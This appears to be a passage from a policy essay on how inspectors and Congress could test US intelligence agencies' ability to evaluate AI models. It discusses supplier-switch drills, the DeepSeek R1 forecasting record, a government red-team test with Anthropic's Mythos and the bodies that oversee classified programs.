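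For the supplier test, the agency can switch off one company's model in a single office for two days without warning the staff. An office that supports live operations should rehearse on a copy of its system. The drill should also cover the testers' own tools, since they may rely on AI agents from the company they are examining. The Pentagon needed about half a year to move most of its classified work off Anthropic's models, so many offices would probably fail this test at first.

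Someone outside the team has to set these tasks and keep the answers. If the agency uses the same tasks every year, its staff will learn to pass them without getting better at anything else.

### Did agencies have to be surprised by DeepSeek?

Senator Mark Warner said DeepSeek caught the intelligence agencies "off guard," which makes the company's R1 model, released on January 20, 2025, a test of their foresight. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering.

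Much was public by then. High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had described a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia chips. In May 2024 DeepSeek offered an earlier model, V2, at such low prices that its Chinese rivals cut theirs. On November 20 it opened a preview of R1 to the public, claimed that it matched OpenAI's o1-preview on some mathematics tests, and said it planned to release the weights. The V3 paper, published in late December, gave figures on training costs.

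A competent tester could therefore have tried the preview on new mathematics problems two months before the full release. The tester could then have forecast that a Chinese company would soon publish a strong reasoning model, but not the panic on January 27, when Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Warner's short remark does not make clear whether the model or the reaction surprised the agencies.

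An inspector with access to the files could look at what analysts wrote between the preview and the release.

| What the files contain | What was probably missing |
|---|---|
| An accurate warning that leaders ignored | Attention at the top |
| A dismissal of the preview by people who never tried it | Technical staff |
| Nothing about DeepSeek | Attention from those who set analysts' priorities |
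| A good assessment of the model, but little on its chips or customers | Collection |

Agencies could test the preview without spies, so a failure to foresee the model itself would suggest that they lacked technical staff or weren't paying attention. Intelligence collection matters more for learning what DeepSeek had not published. Warner complained that the agencies had penetrated so few Chinese technology companies, which suggests that collection was weak too. Reiner told Hindustan Times that there was still a huge gap in understanding how far China had used DeepSeek for military and intelligence purposes.

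Hindsight makes the warning look clearer than it was. Alibaba also released a preview of a reasoning model in November 2024, but it caused no comparable shock. An agency that raised an alarm over every promising Chinese model would have foreseen R1 too, so the inspector should score all of an analyst's forecasts, not just the famous ones. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models about eight months after R1, although agencies may have done classified work much sooner.

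### How much is known about the Mythos test?

One way to judge how well agencies use a frontier model is to look at their work with Anthropic's Mythos. In June 2026 an unnamed official said that Mythos had found flaws in highly sensitive government systems (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the systems together through Project Glasswing, the company's program for finding flaws in important software. The date of the test is not public, but it was before June 11, when Warner mentioned the test at a Senate hearing.

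Warner had spoken of a break-in, but the official said only that Mythos had found certain flaws within hours, which did not mean it could exploit them that quickly. An attacker has to turn a flaw into a working attack and get past any other defenses to break in. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

*Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a red-team exercise in which agencies ran the model against their own systems. It is unclear who designed the exercise. The agencies' staff may have chosen the targets, set up the tools and confirmed the flaws, which would be strong evidence of in-house expertise. If Anthropic's engineers did most of this while officials watched, the exercise would instead be evidence of a good relationship with a supplier.

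An inspector could settle this by asking who wrote the plan, what access the model started with and how much people helped it. She should also ask for a comparison with the agency's own hackers and a cheaper model, since more than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the government in June that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If either found the same flaws in the same time, officials would have learned more about their networks than about Mythos.

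The agency's staff control the systems, so they can check the results without Anthropic. If the model reported 400 flaws and the staff confirmed 30 of 50 chosen at random, the best estimate would be 240 real flaws, with a plausible range of roughly 190 to 290. The staff could then rank the confirmed flaws by danger and begin with the worst.

Repairs can take much longer than the test. If staff can safely repair ten flaws a week, 240 will take 24 weeks. Maintenance can also disrupt a network. In November, work on PHP, a common programming language, caused outages on the NSA's internal classified network for at least two days, according to Matishak (2026) in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*. It is not known whether AI had found the vulnerability involved. The most useful figure for the Mythos test would be the share of dangerous flaws that the agencies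 had repaired six months later, which they have not published.

### Signs of failure

An inspector can find some problems without a formal test by comparing an agency's assessment of a model with the company's system card. Shared phrases are only a weak sign of a problem, because both documents describe the same model. It is more worrying if every number in the assessment came from the company, or if the assessment omits the same subjects as the card.

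Agencies may also let suppliers run all the tests. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed practitioners, who tended to agree that the government lacks dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. This is opinion rather than measurement, but many of the respondents are in a good position to know. The inspector can ask for the raw records of the agency's latest test and see whether an agency employee can explain them without the supplier's help.

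An agency's experts may be missing from the meetings where its leaders make decisions. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its Chief Digital and AI Office, which had reported to the deputy secretary for years, under the head of research and engineering. Some analysts feared that the move would sideline the department's AI work. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, said the move had helped the office work faster, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Both could be right, since an office can deliver software faster and still have less power to stop a bad purchase. Minutes from the meetings on a few large purchases would show whether a tester attended and whether anyone answered the tester's objections.

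Committees can also stop meeting. Military Times reported that the Pentagon's council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that officials from four parts of the department said more collaboration could have eased problems they had in that period. Unclear responsibilities can cause similar problems. In November 2024 the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found that overdue plans and policies had caused confusion between the AI office and the department's chief information officer.

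An agency under pressure to fill its vacancies may hire generalists and give them AI titles, which increases its headcount but not its ability to test models. To check for this, the inspector can ask the three newest "AI specialists" what they tested last month, what went wrong and how they found out, since good testers usually have a lot to say about what went wrong.

### Who can look behind the secrecy

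Outsiders can judge few of these things. Civilian agencies must inventory their uses of AI, but the Pentagon is exempt, according to GAO. The public also cannot see secret test tasks, most test results or the warnings analysts wrote before a surprise. A lack of published successes or failures is therefore poor evidence of whether an agency is competent.

Several official bodies can see more.

| Body | What it can examine | Main limit |
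|---|---|---|
| GAO | Programs and spending, including classified ones | It cannot sue for records of what the president designates as foreign intelligence work |
| Pentagon inspector general | People and records across the department, including the NSA | The secretary can stop an inquiry on national security grounds, though Congress must be told |
| Congressional committees on intelligence and the armed forces | Budgets, classified briefings and documents | They have few technical staff |
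| Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee | The work of GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 | It usually cannot examine current operations, and the prime minister can remove secrets from its reports |

The Department of War's inspector general has already begun such work. On June 29, 2026, the office announced in its *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) that it would check whether the department had carried out earlier recommendations, many of them about AI. Two of the five reports containing those recommendations are classified, including one on how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has integrated Maven. The follow-up can establish whether officials did what they promised. To find out whether the department's staff can test a model, the inspectors would have to set a practical task, and they may need to borrow testers from another agency to judge the answers.

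Public hearings are a poor way to judge whether an agency has the expertise it needs. On November 18, Representative Dan Goldman repeatedly asked Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton whether internal upgrades had caused the NSA's outage and could not get a plain yes or no, according to CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say*. A closed session would allow a fuller answer if someone on the committee's staff knew which follow-up questions to ask.

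Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and have promised more oversight investigations (Lonsdorf, 2026, *Markwayne Mullin testifies before Congress after series of nationwide tech outages*). Their committees could require each agency to report how many planted flaws its testers found and missed, how many days they took to assess a new model, and how long its offices needed to replace a supplier. An agency could give these numbers without revealing the test tasks. Poor scores might still help an enemy, so the committees would have to keep some of them secret, but legislators would learn more from those scores than from a headcount.
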